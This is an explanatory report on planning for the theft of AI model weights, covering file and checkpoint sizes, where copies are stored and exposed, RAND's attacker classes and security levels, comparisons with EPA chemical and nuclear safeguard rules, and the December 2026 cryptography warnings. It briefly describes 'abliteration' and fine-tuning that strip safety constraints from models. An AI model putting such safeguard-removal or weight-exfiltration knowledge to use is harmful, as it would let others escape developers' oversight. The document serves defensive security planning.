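# Worst-Case Planning for the Theft of AI Model Weights

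## Model weights, their copies and the purpose of a worst-case scenario

Model weights are the learned numbers of an AI model. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and they determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. They are stored on disk as ordinary files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer if they have suitable computers and the code that arranges the numbers into a working model. Exfiltration is the security term for the unauthorised transfer of data out of its holder's systems.

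Worst-case planning for weight theft means deciding in advance, by a stated rule, the most harmful theft that a developer or government must be ready for. The planners then base defences, limits on copying and emergency plans on that choice. Governments already plan this way for floods and pandemics. The practice is new for weights, and much of its vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

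### What a thief gains

The weights are the result of nearly everything a developer pays for: computing time, data and research. Training the most powerful models takes billions of dollars, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A thief avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights and harder to keep, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

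The thief also escapes the developer's control. Training builds refusals into the weights, so the stolen files include them, but whoever holds the files can change them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes one such change, "abliteration", which removes a model's safety constraints. Monitoring and account bans don't cover a stolen copy, because the developer carries them out on its own servers. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the model ran on a system it oversaw. The NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, likewise notes that running weights locally limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

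In this respect a thief is in the same position as a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The difference is that nobody decided the stolen model was safe to publish. (Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, copies behaviour without taking weights.)

### How large the files are

The size of a weight file is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes. An illustrative model with 1.8 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, would fill 3.6 terabytes (TB). Developers often round weights to fewer bits so that a model runs on less hardware, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, the illustrative model would fill 0.9 TB. *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, so its files should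 come to roughly 1.4 TB before small overheads.

A training checkpoint, the saved state from which a developer can resume training after a failure, is much larger than the weights alone. Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight using two running averages of its recent corrections. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 bytes per parameter for these averages and a 32-bit master copy of the weights, plus 2 bytes for the 16-bit working copy, for a total of 14. *LLMTailor* (2026) reaches the same total by a different calculation, putting a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model.

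| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 TB |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 3.6 TB |
| Master copy and Adam's two averages | 12 | 21.6 TB |
| The same plus the 16-bit working copy | 14 | 25.2 TB |

The figure of 12 bytes depends on the optimiser. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) notes that Muon, a newer optimiser, stores one average where Adam stores two. With the average and master copy still at 32 bits, that would reduce 21.6 TB to 14.4 TB.

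Most of a checkpoint is of no use to someone who only wants to run the model. The optimiser's data are essential for restarting training, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains, but answering a prompt requires only the weights. The full checkpoint is 21.6 TB, whereas a thief content with the 4-bit version needs to take only 0.9 TB, a factor of 24 less. A planner who assumed that a thief must take the whole checkpoint would badly overestimate how much its size protects the model.

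The size of model weights gives some protection against theft. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy point out that an employee can memorise an idea and pass it on in conversation, but can't do this with terabytes of data, and that so much data is harder to move unnoticed. Still, 0.9 TB of weights fits on one pocket-sized drive.

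### Where the copies are

A store is any place where someone keeps or loads a copy of the weights, and a single model comes to have many. The first is the training cluster, where thousands of chips each hold a slice of the model. Hardware fails so often at this scale that developers save their progress constantly. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day period of training at Meta with 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day. Their own system keeps recent updates in the memory of each machine and a neighbouring one, and saves full snapshots to remote storage. They tested it on only 16 chips, so it illustrates the practice but does not describe any leading laboratory. Some remote archive is standard, however, because it is the only copy that survives the loss of a whole rack of machines. The archive accumulates successive versions during training, and the latest are nearly as capable as the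 finished model.

Researchers then produce variants of the trained model. They fine-tune it for particular tasks, test it, and sometimes make versions that refuse less so they can measure what it could do. RAND treats this research environment as separate from both training and internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use the model. Copies can spread further than policy is meant to allow. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories sometimes still had weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected laboratories to move them back into data centres.

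Releasing a model to the public multiplies the copies of its weights. The NVIDIA A800 chips that Han and colleagues used hold about 80 gigabytes each, so the illustrative model needs at least 45 of them to store its weights at 16 bits each, or 12 at 4 bits, not counting working memory. Each group of inference servers (the machines that answer users' prompts) loads a complete copy, and a popular service runs many groups. Some are in the data centres of partner clouds, which have their own administrators, suppliers and physical guards. The last environment on RAND's list is on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

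Whether outside evaluators add another place where the weights are stored depends on the access they get. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. If evaluators work through an interface on the developer's machines, more people have access, but the weights are not stored anywhere new. If they receive the files, the weights are also stored on the evaluators' servers, which the developer does not run.

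### Where the weights are encrypted and where they must be readable

Developers routinely encrypt weights at rest, meaning on disk, and in transit between sites. RAND's benchmarks include a best effort at encrypting stored weights even at the lowest level of security. The next level requires that a dedicated management system hold all the keys and that weights never cross public or unencrypted channels. An archived checkpoint can therefore stay encrypted for almost its whole life. A thief who copies it needs the key to use it, so the key needs as much protection as the file.

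Encrypting weights while they are in use is harder. To answer a prompt, a chip must multiply by the actual weights, and no method of calculating on encrypted numbers is fast enough for a large model. Every training cluster, inference server and evaluator's machine that is running the model therefore holds a readable copy. Confidential computing limits where in the machine that copy exists. The processor keeps its memory encrypted, decrypts data only within a protected boundary, and shuts out even the machine's administrator. RAND places confidential computing at the fourth of its five security levels, with the qualification "when available".

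Another protection is software that lets researchers query or fine-tune a model without letting them copy its weights. This is practical because few people who use weights need to read the files themselves. RAND recommends such copy-resistant interfaces from its third security level upwards.

### Worst case, reasonable worst case and expected loss

The worst case is the largest loss that anyone can coherently describe, however improbable. It is a poor basis for a plan because a planner can always add one more misfortune. British planners therefore use a reasonable worst case, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under a Cabinet Office document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be a "challenging yet plausible" manifestation of the risk.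 The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) states that the scenario is not a forecast, and its assessors estimate likelihood and impact only after drafting it. For the national register, assessors judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster.

Expected loss, by contrast, multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* takes a similar approach, estimating risk from probability and severity together.

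The measures can put the same two risks in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside evaluator holds an older model. Over two years there is a 20% chance that someone steals it, and the theft would do $50 million of harm. The developer's archive holds the newest model. There the planners see a 1% chance of a theft that does $600 million of harm and a further 0.01% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The expected losses are:

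- evaluator: 0.20 × $50 million = $10 million
- archive: (0.01 × $600 million) + (0.0001 × $10,000 million) = $7 million

The evaluator has the higher expected loss, but the archive has the larger plain worst case, at $10 billion against $50 million. The archive also ranks first, at $600 million, under a reasonable worst case that excludes the 0.01% catastrophe. If a stricter panel excluded every scenario with a probability below 2%, no archive scenario would remain and the evaluator would rank first again. A reasonable worst case therefore relies on a rough judgement of probability to decide which events count, but does not weight those events by how likely they are.

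That is an advantage where probabilities are hard to know. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) describes how to compute a scenario's probability by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. The archive's 1% might come from a 50% chance that a capable thief tries, a 20% chance that the thief then gets in, a 20% chance that the thief, once in, gets the files out, and a 50% chance that the thief can then use them. If the chance of getting in were 60%, the product would be 3%, the archive's expected loss would be $19 million, and the ranking would reverse. Very little public evidence could correct such an error. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Unlike a flood, a theft also involves an adversary who looks at the defences before choosing a target.

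The argument for expected loss is that it helps a developer decide where to direct its money and attention. A developer that looked only at the $600 million would spend on the archive and leave the evaluator with a one-in-five chance of a theft. British planners do not face quite this choice, because they plot both likelihood and impact for every scenario. For weights, it is sensible to use the worst-case scenario to set what the defences must withstand, and expected loss, with wide margins, to compare ways of paying for them.

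### What planners do with the scenario

A planning scenario helps people make decisions before an emergency. The British pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill, so the government's guide advises businesses to prepare for prolonged staff absences. Having a shared number matters more than having an accurate one, because it lets everyone prepare for the same thing.

For weights, the corresponding number is the planning loss, which is the harm that planners assume will follow if the worst plausible thief obtains a usable copy from a given store. It helps planners decide how strongly to defend that store and where copies may go. If the planning loss for the newest model is too high for an evaluator's level of security, the developer can keep the files and offer access through an interface, or offer a less capable model. Planners also use the planning loss to write the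 emergency plan, including who may cut network links and revoke keys, which officials to call, and what misuse to expect from a model that nobody is monitoring. RAND called limiting the harm after a theft important but left it outside the scope of its study.

All of these uses depend on who the worst plausible thief is. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each should stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which the table condenses. (They write WSL for the weight levels, to keep them apart from a new set for research secrets.)

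| Attacker class | Roughly equivalent effort | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
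| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of OC5 |

The wording grows more cautious towards the bottom, and even SL5 requires only a plausible claim of protection. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. A planner who prepares only for attacks up to OC4 is assuming that no such state will make the model one of its few highest priorities. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic face this decision now, as security assessments cited by ProtoThema place them at or slightly below the third level.

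A security level describes the system that holds a model's weights rather than the model itself, so the same weights can have SL3 defences in a data centre and SL1 defences on a forgotten laptop. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways thieves bypass a primary security system entirely.

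## How rules for chemical and nuclear hazards define the worst case

Regulators of dangerous chemicals have chosen worst-case scenarios by formula for decades. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals. There are about 11,500 of these sites, from oil refineries to water treatment works, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. The owner of each site must calculate how far away the worst accidental release into the air could cause harm. The *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (40 CFR Part 68) fix nearly every input to that calculation.

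### The amount, the release and the weather

Under section 68.25, the owner starts with the greatest amount in any single vessel or pipe. "Vessel" means any container, from a reactor to a drum.

The worst-case quantity is the most that the vessel holds in practice, which may be less than its capacity. If a written procedure keeps a 60-tonne tank half full, the owner can start from 30 tonnes. According to EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*, the agency allows this because such procedures have a good record and because the allowance encourages plants to keep less of the chemical. However, plants often leave room in a tank so that it can take material from elsewhere during an emergency, and the owner must count whatever would then flow in. If a shutdown could add 10 tonnes to the half-full tank, the worst-case quantity is 40 tonnes.

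The owner then assumes that a toxic gas escapes completely within 10 minutes, so 40 tonnes would leave the tank at 4 tonnes a minute. A toxic liquid is assumed to spill all at once and spread into a pool one centimetre deep, from which it evaporates. At that depth, 100 cubic metres of liquid would cover 10,000 square metres. A wall that confined the pool to 500 square metres would reduce the evaporating surface by a factor of 20, and the owner may count the wall if it would survive the accident. The owner may not count alarms and automatic valves in the worst case, because they need power or people to work. For a flammable gas, the owner assumes that the entire amount forms a cloud and explodes.

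Section 68.22 requires owners to assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, and air in stability class F, which is so still that a cloud mixes slowly and stays concentrated. They must also assume the highest temperature of the previous three years. Class F occurs on calm nights and the highest temperatures in the afternoon, so these conditions would hardly ever occur together. An owner may assume a stronger wind or less stable air only if local records show that this was always the case during the previous three years.

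### When a smaller vessel sets the scenario

The owner calculates how far from the vessel the release would still reach an "endpoint", a fixed level of harm. For a toxic chemical, the endpoint is a listed concentration in the air. For an explosion, it is a pressure wave of one pound per square inch, enough to shatter windows. The owner then estimates how many people live within that distance of the vessel.

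Summaries of the rule often stop at "the largest tank", but that is only the starting point. The regulations define a worst-case release as the largest quantity from one failure "that results in the greatest distance to an endpoint", and those two conditions can point to different vessels. EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* settles the matter in favour of distance. A smaller vessel sets the scenario if its higher temperature or pressure, or its position near the edge of the site, would carry harm farther beyond the boundary. (The clause is now 68.25(i); older guidance cites it as 68.25(h).)

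In an invented example, a plant's largest tank stands 800 metres inside the fence, and its gas would stay dangerous for 2,000 metres, so the harm would extend 1,200 metres beyond the fence. A smaller tank's gas would stay dangerous for only 1,500 metres, but that tank stands 100 metres inside the fence. The smaller tank is the worst case because its harm would extend 1,400 metres beyond the fence.

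An owner can't always tell from an inventory which vessel would produce the worst case. According to EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed*, the owner may have to run the calculation for each regulated substance in every process the rule covers. A site may also have to report more than one worst case. For example, if a release at the north end would threaten a school that the main scenario would not reach, the owner must submit a separate scenario for that release.

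A process qualifies for the lightest requirements if its worst case would not reach any place where members of the public could be, it has caused no serious harm off the site in the past five years, and the owner has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders. Owners must review the analysis at least every five years. If a change at the plant might double or halve the distance the worst case would reach, they must redo the analysis within six months.

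EPA last amended section 68.25 in 1999. In February 2026 it proposed undoing much of a 2024 expansion of the program. Its list of changes covers audits, safer technology, employee participation and public information, but not how to calculate the worst case. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) reported that EPA expected to publish the final rule late in the year.

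### Why the rule does not add separate vessels together

EPA's *Do quantities in co-located vessels have to be aggregated* states that the owner assumes the release of the largest amount in a single vessel, even when several vessels stand side by side in one process. A site with twenty identical tanks therefore has the same worst-case quantity as a site with one. EPA's *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated* applies the same rule to two vessels joined by a pipe with a closed valve. EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* explains that computer models of the gas cloud do not have to account for how one vessel's failure might affect another.

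The regulations group vessels to decide whether a site holds enough of a chemical to be covered, but not to calculate the worst case. For coverage, the owner treats connected vessels, and separate ones close enough to be involved in the same release, as a single process.

EPA bases its answers on the wording of the definition. The physical argument for that definition is that tanks usually fail one at a time. If two tanks each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing completely in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 100 million, which a planner could reasonably ignore. But if the failure of either tank has a 10% chance of destroying the other, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 50,000, which is 2,000 times as high. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one fault causes several protections or vessels to fail at once.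 A fire that spreads from tank to tank has much the same effect.

EPA raised this problem in July 2014, when it asked the public whether the rule underestimated the danger from many small containers stored together. It thought the single-vessel method gave reasonable estimates in most cases but had doubts about places such as chemical warehouses, where each container may hold only a few pounds. Its main example was a fire at a Praxair gas distribution site in St. Louis in June 2005. The fire started in one propylene cylinder, spread to nearby cylinders and consumed 8,000 of them, almost the site's entire stock of flammable gas. Exploding cylinders flew up to 800 feet into the air and started fires in the surrounding community. EPA also cited a 2006 fire among small containers at a hazardous waste site in Apex, North Carolina, that led 16,000 people to evacuate.

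For a store like the one in St. Louis, the single-vessel rule gives a worst case of one cylinder. EPA asked whether owners should add up all the containers in a process or only those in one storage area, and how far apart containers must be to count separately. It also asked about barriers that might stop a fire from spreading and neighbouring plants linked by pipelines. None of these ideas became part of section 68.25. The 2005 and 2006 fires are good evidence that the rule can set the worst case far too low where one event can reach many small containers.

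### Connected containers under the Clean Water Act

EPA's second worst-case rule, for spills into water, counts connected tanks together, unlike the first. Congress called for such planning in 1990, but EPA didn't issue the rule for hazardous substances other than oil until 2024, after environmental groups sued. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Worst case discharge* (40 CFR 118.10), the owner uses the greatest of three amounts: the contents of the fullest separate container, the total in any group of interconnected containers, or the amount in pipes.

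EPA's *Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plans* (2024) explains which tanks count as "interconnected". Two tanks count together even if workers only sometimes join them with a hose, because a rupture during a transfer could empty both. The contents of the pipe or hose count as well. The owner must assume that automatic shutoff valves fail. To separately count tanks that share piping, the owner must supply evidence that the plant does not operate them as one unit.

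The two rules can give different quantities for the same site. For example, a site might have three tanks holding 40, 30 and 30 tonnes, connected by pipes with closed valves, and a separate fourth tank holding 60 tonnes. The starting quantity is 60 tonnes under the air rule, but 100 tonnes plus whatever is in the pipes under the water rule.

Even the water rule's worst case does not cover the whole site. The statute defines it as the "largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather conditions". EPA quotes the congressional report behind the law, under which this discharge should be worse than the largest spill to date but is unlikely to be everything a facility stores. The worst case is therefore limited to what one failure could reach through a physical connection. EPA also rejected a suggestion to measure the worst case by the dollar value of the damage, reasoning that this would be very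 hard to assess and would change with inflation and the price of equipment and labour.

No site has yet had to comply. EPA's *Compliance Date Extension* (2026) moves the deadline for plans from June 2027 to June 2030. According to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026), EPA acknowledged that it had not yet identified models that could simulate how all 296 listed substances travel over land and through water. EPA is also reconsidering other parts of the rule. In *Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plans; Amendment Reconsideration* (2026), it asks whether very small containers should count towards the total that brings a site under the rule. In 2024 it decided that they should, partly because small quantities can add up to substantial harm.

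### The alternative scenario

A scenario that assumes still air, a complete release and failed valves is a poor guide to the accident that a fire brigade will probably face. Section 68.28 of the air rule therefore requires owners to prepare at least one "alternative" scenario for each toxic substance, and one to represent all the flammable substances. Each alternative scenario must be more likely than the worst case. It must also reach an endpoint beyond the site, unless no such scenario exists, so that an owner can't satisfy the requirement with a trivial leak.

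The regulations suggest starting points for the alternative scenario, such as a split transfer hose, a leaking weld or valve, an overfilled vessel, or a punctured shipping container. Owners must consider the site's accidents over the past five years and the failures they identified in their own hazard reviews. They may assume typical weather, and they may count active protections such as automatic valves if these would still work after the event that caused the release. These assumptions usually make the alternative scenario less severe than the worst case, as well as more likely.

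Local officials can use the calm-night release to see how large an area might need protection, and the split hose as a realistic scenario to rehearse. Keeping the scenarios separate also removes a temptation to make the worst case milder to make it useful for training.

### Significant quantities and missing nuclear material

For weapon-usable nuclear material, the main danger is that someone will take enough to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons, uses a threshold called a significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

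Inspectors look for losses of this size by material accounting, which resembles a stock check in a shop. They add what arrived to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with a new measurement. For an invented plutonium store:

- opening stock: 500 kg
- received: 120 kg
- shipped: 110 kg
- expected stock: 500 + 120 − 110 = 510 kg
- measured stock: 506 kg
- material unaccounted for: 510 − 506 = 4 kg

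The missing 4 kilograms are half a significant quantity. They may have been stolen, or the shortfall may come from measurement error or material stuck in the pipes. If the typical error (one standard deviation) for the whole balance is 2 kilograms, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large about 2% of the time.

The method is weakest at large plants that process material in bulk. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, in its annual balance. So inspectors also use cameras and seals, and they check stocks more than once a year. For plutonium in a form that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, the IAEA's traditional goal is to detect a loss within about a month.

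Material accounting addresses slow theft, which the chemical rules leave out. Someone who steals 1 kilogram eight times ends up with a significant quantity, although no single loss looks dramatic. The size of the largest container is a poor measure of that risk.

### The design-basis threat

A design-basis threat is a written description of the attackers that guards at a nuclear site must be able to stop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two such descriptions in section 73.1 of title 10 of the federal regulations, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for the theft of weapon-usable material. In both, the attackers are well trained and willing to kill or die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may have an insider's help, and may also attack computer systems. The NRC withholds the more detailed characteristics from the public. It tests guard forces with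 mock attacks.

The theft version applies to sites holding a "formula quantity", which is 5,000 grams or more under this sum, where the uranium-235 is in highly enriched uranium:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A site with 3,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 900 grams of plutonium scores 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250, so it must meet the standard. Plutonium alone reaches the threshold at 2 kilograms, a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. A lower threshold makes sense for guarding sites because a thief could combine material from several of them.

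A planner using a design-basis threat specifies an attacker and checks whether the defences would hold, without estimating how likely the attack is. RAND's security levels for weights use the same idea. Under 10 CFR 50.13, however, the NRC doesn't require reactor owners to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. Choosing the attacker therefore includes deciding which defences the owner must provide and which the state must provide.

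### The assumptions behind each rule

A planner who borrows one of these rules for model weights also borrows its assumptions, which the table sets out.

| Rule | Conserved quantity | What can fail together | How harm depends on amount and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA air rule | Assumed | Nothing beyond one vessel or pipe | Grows with amount, fades with distance |
| Clean Water Act rule | Assumed | All containers in one connected group | Grows with amount, fades along the path over land and water |
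| Significant quantity and material accounting | Essential to the method | Any number of small losses can add up | Crosses a threshold at one weapon's worth; distance plays no part |
| Design-basis threat | Not needed to define the attacker | Whatever the specified attackers and their insider can defeat | The amount held determines which sites need the defence; distance plays no part |

Chemicals and plutonium are conserved, meaning the same material can't be in two places at once, so a loss leaves a measurable gap. For the same reason, an owner who divides 60 tonnes of a chemical equally between two isolated tanks cuts the starting quantity under either chemical rule to 30 tonnes. The division makes people safer only if the tanks fail independently.

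The EPA endpoint is workable because a gas cloud thins as it spreads. Beyond some radius the concentration is no longer dangerous, and officials can draw that radius on a map. Stolen plutonium has no such radius because the thief can carry it anywhere. The IAEA and the NRC therefore set thresholds for the amount of material, without considering where the harm would eventually occur.

Regulators who use a design-basis threat assume that real attackers will be no stronger than the ones it describes. They can't confirm this by measurement, as they can the contents of a tank, so they have to revise the description as their view of the threat changes. The NRC strengthened its version after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

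## How stored weights differ from stored hazardous material

Unlike a stock of chemicals or plutonium, model weights can be multiplied by copying, and their danger does not fade with distance as a gas cloud's does. This comparison is original analysis but draws on published work about encryption, computer hardware and open-weight models.

### A theft leaves nothing missing

When someone steals plutonium, material accounting may reveal the shortfall weeks later. Copying the illustrative 1.8-trillion-parameter model leaves all 3.6 TB in place, and the checksum, a short number computed from every bit of a file, stays the same. Even hourly checks of the archive would therefore not reveal the theft.

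An inspector can weigh a store of plutonium a month after a theft and still find that some is missing. Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so a developer has to detect the copying itself by logging who reads the files and measuring the traffic that leaves the network. A developer who kept no access log can't reconstruct one later, and may learn of the theft only when somebody uses or publishes the model.

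Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies these terms to the inputs of AI. Chips are both rival and excludable. A hacker who breaks in can use a company's chips only until the company notices and shuts the hacker out. Data and algorithms are barely rival or excludable once they are public, because anyone can copy and reshare them at almost no cost, even if the original website takes them down. Stolen weights are similar, because a hacker who is shut out of the servers loses access to the chips but keeps the weights.

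Dividing a chemical between two sites leaves less at each, but a developer who starts serving a model from a second data centre has a complete copy at both, so the first site is no less attractive to a thief than before.

### Copies that nobody can recall

One stolen copy of a model's weights can become many. If every holder gave a copy to one new person each week, there would be 1,024 copies after ten weeks, and each would work as well as the original.

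An intelligence service that stole model weights to gain an advantage would probably keep them secret, while a criminal might sell them to several buyers and an activist might publish them. But even the intelligence service has to store its copy somewhere, and a second thief could steal it from there. A planner should therefore treat publication as a plausible outcome of any theft, even if a single secret copy is more likely.

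Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can pass it on without the developer's knowledge, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is hard to track where these models spread, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This evidence comes from deliberate releases rather than thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that stolen weights would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations, because a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that encourages developers to be careful.

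Recovering stolen weights does not undo the theft either. Police might seize the thief's drive, or the thief might agree to delete the file, but neither would prove that no other copy exists. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted message to a locked safe. A person who returns the safe unopened can no longer read what is inside, but a person who returns an encrypted file may have kept a duplicate that can be read if the key is ever revealed. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) states that, for ordinary data, a certificate of deletion can show only that one copy is gone.

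Both papers describe getting around this limit by encoding the data in quantum states. These can't in general be copied, and the measurement that produces the certificate disturbs them. This method doesn't help a developer whose weights are on ordinary disks. The developer would have to encode the data before anyone else received it, and the recipient would have to cooperate. A chip also needs the weights as ordinary numbers to run the model, and anyone who can read those numbers can copy them.

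### Computing power matters more than distance

Officials can't draw a danger zone around stored weights as they can around a chemical tank, because a thief can send a copy anywhere in the world over a network without degrading it. The people it harms may live on a different continent from both the developer and the thief.

The thief's computing power is a better limit on the harm. Even in its 4-bit version, the illustrative model needs at least 12 chips. Chips, like plutonium but unlike weights, can be held by only one party at a time. A government can restrict their sale, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. These measures would hinder a thief who has to rent chips, but not a state with its own data centres. Twelve chips are also too few to attract much attention. Harms that depend on scale, such as running thousands of copies of the model at once to attack computer networks,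 need more chips. A planner for weights could therefore ask how many chips the worst plausible thief could obtain, much as EPA asks how far a gas cloud would travel.

Weights also differ in how the danger depends on the amount stolen. Half a tank of chlorine is still dangerous, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. If that is right, the IAEA's significant quantity, a threshold, is a better guide than EPA's sliding scale.

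### How long a readable copy exists

A chemical's volatility is how readily it disperses into the air. For weights, volatility can usefully mean either how long a readable copy exists or how fast the value or danger of a stolen copy changes.

The only readable copy of the weights may be in the memory of a running machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that without confidential computing, the weights are also exposed on the links between chips. Someone with physical access to the machine might read them there.

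Ordinary server memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a developer who suspects an intruder can shut a server down to destroy the readable copy of the weights in its memory. A chemical plant has no comparable way to destroy the contents of a full tank. The encrypted file on disk survives, so the developer can restart the service later. The shutdown does not affect any copy the intruder has already taken.

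*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that confidential computing uses keys fused into the processor to protect the weights while the server runs. In the Blackwell benchmarks, a model protected this way ran almost as fast as an unprotected one after changes to software and settings.

Confidential computing faces obstacles besides speed. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), scores from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields placed it fourth in importance among the ways to improve AI security. The paper reports a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Most current projects also protect models that are answering prompts rather than models in training, although training handles checkpoints that represent months of computing. A planner should therefore assume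 that a training cluster holds readable weights unless its operator can show otherwise.

### Why a stolen encrypted copy is a delayed loss

The theft of an encrypted file should be recorded as a loss even if the thief lacks the key. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) points out that nothing can stop the holder of an encrypted file from keeping it forever. The thief has to pay only for storage, and can read the whole file if the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption method.

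If the developer re-encrypts its own file with a new key, the thief's copy will still open with the old one. To protect the stolen copy, the developer has to destroy the old key everywhere, including in backups and at partner companies. The thief would then have to break the encryption itself. But the developer can't be certain that every copy of the key is gone, because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and someone could have written it on a slip of paper.

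An emergency plan should therefore keep a stolen encrypted copy on record as a pending loss. The record should name the model, the encryption method, and everyone who ever had access to the key, and give the date after which the model would no longer be worth protecting.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

How long encryption will last became a more urgent question in December 2026. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects secret US government networks, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. It told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. The NSA and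 two other US bodies said in a joint statement that day that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The two statements appear to conflict because they are about different periods. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, said the joint statement was about the danger today, whereas the NSA was worried about data that adversaries collect now and decrypt later. He advised organisations to compare how long their data must stay secret with how long their encryption will hold.

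On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and will move their critical systems sooner.

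Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA had named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The joint company statement three days later named two companies but no algorithms, and OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The public therefore doesn't know how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, or what equipment an attacker would need. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several widely used methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe those methods as broken.

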